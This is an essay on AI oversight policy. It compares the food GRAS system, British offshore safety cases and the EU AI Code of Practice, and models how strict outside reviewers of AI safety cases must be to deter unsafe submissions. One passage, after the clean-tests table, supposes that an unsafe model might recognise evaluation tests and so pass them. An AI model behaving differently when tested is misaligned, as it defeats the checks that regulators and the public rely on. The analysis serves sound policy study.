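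According to the FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, a company that uses the exception and relies on scientific studies needs the "same quantity and quality" of evidence as it would for approval of a food additive. Formally, the company has the same burden of proof and much the same standard to meet either way, but under the exception it can decide for itself whether its argument meets that standard.

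Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, went through the 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012, to see who had judged each ingredient safe:

| Who made the safety determination | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer chose | 60 | 13.3% |
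| A panel that the manufacturer or its consulting firm chose | 290 | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0 | 0% |

The panels drew on a small group of people. Of the 290 panels, one person sat on 128, and 225 included at least one of the ten busiest experts. Neltner and colleagues doubted that a shortage of experts explained this, since one professional institute had certified 1,200 food scientists. Matouskova and colleagues later examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found that seven people filled 46% of the panel seats. They also found that, although the FDA had published draft advice on avoiding conflicts of interest in 2017, no panel from the next three years followed it.

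Neither study shows that unsafe ingredients got through. Neltner and colleagues acknowledge that a conflict of interest doesn't prove bias, and they didn't check whether any of the decisions were wrong. They also had no comparable data on companies that never sent a notice, which may well have been less careful.

Their account of caffeinated alcoholic drinks is more troubling. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, the FDA asked four manufacturers whether they had determined that adding caffeine to alcohol was GRAS. None of them had. The law put the burden of proof on these companies, but they had been able to sell the drinks without being asked for proof. The researchers found no other case in those 15 years of the FDA asking for a determination it hadn't received.

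In August 2026, the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026) proposed making notices compulsory. But a company could still sell an ingredient before sending the notice and throughout the FDA's review, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026). The FDA would have 45 days to decide whether to file the notice and 180 days to evaluate it, with up to two extensions of 90 days each, so people could be eating the ingredient for more than a year before the review ended. Companies could register ingredients already on the market without initially submitting a safety analysis, and the FDA proposed no new penalty for failing to send a notice.

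CSPI (2026), a consumer group, called the proposal an important step but objected that it lacked clear enforcement and left a gap for thousands of chemicals already in food. Sherman (2026) reported in *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* that FDA officials repeated at an October webinar that qualifying uses would remain exempt from approval before sale. The public can comment until December 9, and the voluntary system stays in place unless the FDA issues a final rule. The proposal would increase the companies' burden of production but still let them accept their own arguments.

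### British offshore installations

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

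Regulations followed in 1992. Under the current version, an operator may not run a production installation until the authority has accepted its safety case. For a new installation, the operator must also notify the authority of the design, which gives officials a chance to object while the plans are still fairly easy to change.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator at the time, had to assess the whole existing industry within a few years. By November 30, 1995, it had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE accepted many of them only after the operators had committed to major improvements. An operator that can't run its platform without acceptance has a strong reason to agree to such improvements. The number of refusals is therefore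 a poor measure of how much a regulator demands, though we can't tell from this record whether HSE would ever have shut down a working platform.

The evidence on outcomes is encouraging but limited. HSE's official review, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), drew on five studies. It estimated that the regime had cut the average risk to an individual by about 70%, as Oil & Gas Journal reports. But that estimate came from a sample of the operating companies' own calculations of how much safer their installations had become, and the companies had an interest in the result.

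Acheampong and other researchers at Aberdeen University later wrote that industry managers believed in the regime, although very little analysis had tested its effect. They studied leaks of oil and gas, which can cause fires and explosions like those on Piper Alpha. Energy Voice reported that, after controlling for factors such as the age and type of the installation, they found that leaks fell by an average of 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, a total drop of about 40% over 16 years.

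The researchers attribute the decline to the safety case regime, but their data begin in 1995, when the safety cases for existing installations had already been accepted. This makes it hard to separate the regime's effect from that of other things that improved year by year, such as equipment or training.

Much else had changed since 1988. The safety case was one of 106 recommendations. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE, and new rules covered fires, explosions, emergency response and the design of installations. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written when Barrell ran HSE's offshore division, already outlined further legal reforms alongside the safety case regulations. The recent deaths of 167 people might also have made the companies more careful under any rules.

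Even if the regime caused the whole improvement, the figures wouldn't show how much came from outside acceptance. The requirements to write a safety case and to get it accepted began at the same time, and some operators may have found and fixed hazards simply by writing the case. The best evidence that outside acceptance itself helped is the improvements operators promised before HSE would accept their cases.

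Confidence in the regime spread anyway. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, people called for the United States to replace its detailed offshore rules with something closer to the British system, according to Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market or society at large. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't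 sign must show another way that it complies with the law.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, the developer has to produce something close to a safety case:

1. It writes a framework that defines when a systemic risk is acceptable, and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.
2. It assesses each systemic risk from the model and compares the results with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin.
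3. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures first, such as adding safeguards or restricting the release.
4. It sends the AI Office a model report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and names conditions under which the justification would stop holding.

The developer must send the report by the time it puts the model on the market, so the AI Office may not receive it until launch day. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it supplies an interim version with the justification at once.

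The Code constrains how a developer writes its criteria more than how strict they are. For the main risks, the developer defines measurable tiers, mostly in terms of a model's abilities, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The Code doesn't set a maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe or how confident the developer must be that the risk is below it. Two developers could sign it, set different limits and both report that their risks are acceptable.

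OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the Code, and it assigns oversight of these risks for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It also promises to update a model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for instance after further training or a serious incident. This duty is useful because an argument that was sound at launch can fail later, but OpenAI itself decides whether its justification still holds.

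The Code also calls for independent outside evaluations of many models, but the developer picks the evaluators. The developer can skip these evaluations if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluators.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently faces fines of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

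An offshore oil company has to wait for an outside body to accept its argument, but an AI developer can release its model in the EU without that acceptance. If officials read the developer's report and can't decide whether the argument is good enough, the model remains available. To take it off the market, they have to justify a decision that the developer can challenge in court.

| Regime | Who accepts the argument before use | If the outside body can't decide |
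|---|---|---|
| GRAS ingredient | The company | The company may sell it |
| British offshore installation | The regulator | The operator may not run it |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer may release the model and keep it on the market |

The Code still goes further than the laws in force in the United States. The developer must give its full reasoning, not just a summary, to officials who can test the model and have it withdrawn. If the reasoning is poor, those officials may be able to penalise the developer for assessing the risk badly without first proving that the model is dangerous. A developer that expects a careful reader may also write a better argument. The effect of these requirements depends on how often the AI Office challenges a justification. Challenging one will be harder because the developer can set its own limit.

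### How strict an outside judge must be

An outside body's power to refuse a model achieves little if that body often approves unsafe models by mistake. Bates, Jordan and colleagues examined this problem in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), using a drug company and a regulator as their example. The company knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works, and it decides whether to pay for a trial. The regulator's standard therefore affects which drugs companies submit, as well as which ones pass.

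The same reasoning applies to a developer that knows its model is unsafe. Suppose applying for approval costs c, approval is worth V, and the judge wrongly approves an unsafe model with probability α. The developer's average gain from applying is α × V − c, so it has no reason to apply if

α < c / V.

If approval is worth $1 billion and applying costs $10 million, the false-approval rate must be below 1% to make submitting an unsafe model unprofitable. At a rate of 5%, which many scientists would find respectable, a developer would gain an average of $40 million per unsafe model submitted (0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million), so the judge would face many more of them.

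When a company decides whether to accept its own argument, α is close to 1 for a model it wants to release, so the condition fails unless preparing the argument costs more than the release is worth.

The judge must be stricter when the model is more valuable. In every row of the table below, applying costs $10 million. The last column gives the number of clean tests a judge would have to require to keep a model that fails 1% of the time from passing more often than the condition allows.

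| Value of approval | Highest false-approval rate that deters | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | About 230 |
| $1 billion | 1% | About 460 |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | About 690 |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | About 920 |

Each tenfold rise in value requires only about 230 more tests, so a strict standard seems practical. But if an unsafe model recognises the tests, α could stay near 1 no matter how many the judge requires.

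Only costs that the developer can still avoid count towards c. Training costs don't count, because the developer has already paid them by the time it applies. Second attempts are also cheaper. If a refused developer can adjust its paperwork and try again for $1 million, the judge's error rate on the second attempt must be below 0.1%. A judge who becomes more lenient after a few improvements could invite repeated applications.

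A penalty makes deterrence easier. Suppose the developer puts down a deposit of F and loses it if the judge refuses the model. The condition becomes

α < (c + F) / (V + F).

A $100 million deposit can deter a developer that knows its model is unsafe, as long as the judge wrongly approves no more than 10% of unsafe models. But developers of safe models would also lose the deposit whenever the judge wrongly refused them, and a small company might not risk it.

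The EU relies on penalties after release. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could earn $1 billion by releasing an unsafe model. If the Commission catches it, the developer loses those earnings and pays the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. The release loses money on average only if the chance of being caught is above 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%, which is a high rate of detection for a risk that might not appear for years.

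A regulator can also grant partial approval. Bates and colleagues show how a regulator can tie a company's gains to the strength of its evidence. An AI regulator could first allow release only to a few vetted customers. If that stage is worth $5 million to the developer and applying costs $10 million, a developer that knows its model will fail the next stage would lose $5 million by applying, even if the regulator approves every first-stage application.

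All of this concerns developers that know or strongly suspect that their model is unsafe. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will apply anyway, and the public then depends on the judge to notice the mistake. The judge must also approve safe models often enough to make applying worthwhile. If approval is worth $20 million to a small developer and applying costs $10 million, the developer won't apply unless it has at least a 50% chance of approval.

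### The costs of waiting for approval

Review by an outside body delays every release that needs approval, including the safe ones. Outside reviews of AI safety arguments have taken between two weeks and three months. If a model leads its rivals for six months, a three-month review uses up half of that lead.

A law could set a deadline for the judge, but it would also have to specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the developer could then release the model without approval, a judge who was still in doubt could no longer hold it back. The models that were hardest to assess would again be released unless they were shown to be dangerous.

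Outside review would require a fairly small number of people. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If ten developers each released four models a year, reviews of that size would occupy about 13 people full-time, and reviews five times as thorough would occupy about 67. A government could easily pay for that, but finding the people would be harder, since they have to understand frontier models well enough to argue with those who built them, and the same developers are trying to hire them. Unlike food companies, which could have found other toxicologists, an AI regulator might have no other reviewers to choose from.

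A regulator can also grow too close to the companies it oversees, which economists call capture. Before the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both developing North Sea oil and safety on the platforms, and Cullen recommended moving safety to a separate body. The United States would face a similar question with frontier models, because the Commerce Department houses the government's model testers and is also responsible for promoting American business. Officials who hope to work for a developer later may also be lenient, even in an agency responsible only for safety.

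The most serious objection comes from medicine. Critics of the FDA argue that it has kept drugs off the market that were reasonably safe and would have helped people. A regulator that approves a harmful drug can expect hearings and headlines about the victims, but people who die because it held back a useful drug usually never learn that the drug could have saved them. Officials therefore have a reason to be more cautious than patients would want.

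The FDA's caution has sometimes been right. In the early 1960s it held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. But in December 2020 it authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine nine days after Britain did. In both cases the FDA wanted more time to look at the evidence, and nobody could have been certain beforehand which wait would be worthwhile.

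The medical comparison applies best to harms that fall mainly on a model's users. A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably accept a risky drug, and a programmer may accept a coding assistant that makes mistakes. But someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to cause never agreed to that risk. An authority could therefore consider only catastrophic risks when deciding whether to approve a model, and leave the quality of medical or legal advice to other laws.

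The authority could still be wrong about the catastrophic risks themselves. Requiring it to publish its reasons for each refusal would help, as would allowing appeals to other experts. But if developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it, the model would stay off the market while an appeal is pending.

### Proposals for examiners and shared thresholds

AI companies' proposals in late 2026 would give outsiders more access or make developers' limits more similar. Either change would help an outside body judge safety cases, but none of the proposals would create such a body.

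Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside the companies, and Altman has promised examiners employee-like access. Under either arrangement, examiners could read a hazard log as engineers wrote it and ask about a failed test the same day, without waiting for a polished report. But the developer would still judge its own argument unless a law or contract also let the examiners refuse a release.

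An examiner could get more power in stages. At first, a developer might only have to answer each objection in writing before release. A stricter rule would delay the release until the examiner had finished, and a stricter one still would require the examiner's consent. The first two rules would prevent a developer from releasing a model before the review was finished, as happened with Opus 4, but the developer could still release it if the examiner had doubts. Only a consent requirement would give the examiner the final decision. The examiner would then need protection from dismissal, because a developer that could replace an unwelcome examiner would still control that decision.

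By contrast, under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would report imminent dangers, a court would judge them, and the government would bear the burden of proof.

OpenAI has proposed that developers use the same thresholds for dangerous abilities. This would address a weakness of the EU Code, which lets each developer choose its own criteria, and would make it harder for a company to loosen its limit just before a launch. It could also ease the pressure to match the least careful competitor, if that competitor adopted the thresholds too.

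But developers can share a threshold and still disagree about whether a model's risk is below it. Suppose three developers agree on a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, and each has a model like model C, with a risk between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 50. The first uses the upper bound and holds its model back. The second uses the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 1,600, and releases its model. The third also releases, because nobody has shown that the risk is above the limit. To treat the three models alike, the agreement would also need a standard of proof and one body to apply it.

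If developers each applied the shared threshold to their own models, they would still be judging themselves. An industry body could apply it instead, but its members might want to delay competitors, or to go easy on them in the hope of the same treatment later. A government agency would have no product to sell, though the industry could still capture it. Resident examiners could supply evidence to a regulator like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed, and the regulator could use a threshold developers had already agreed on as a starting point for its own limits.
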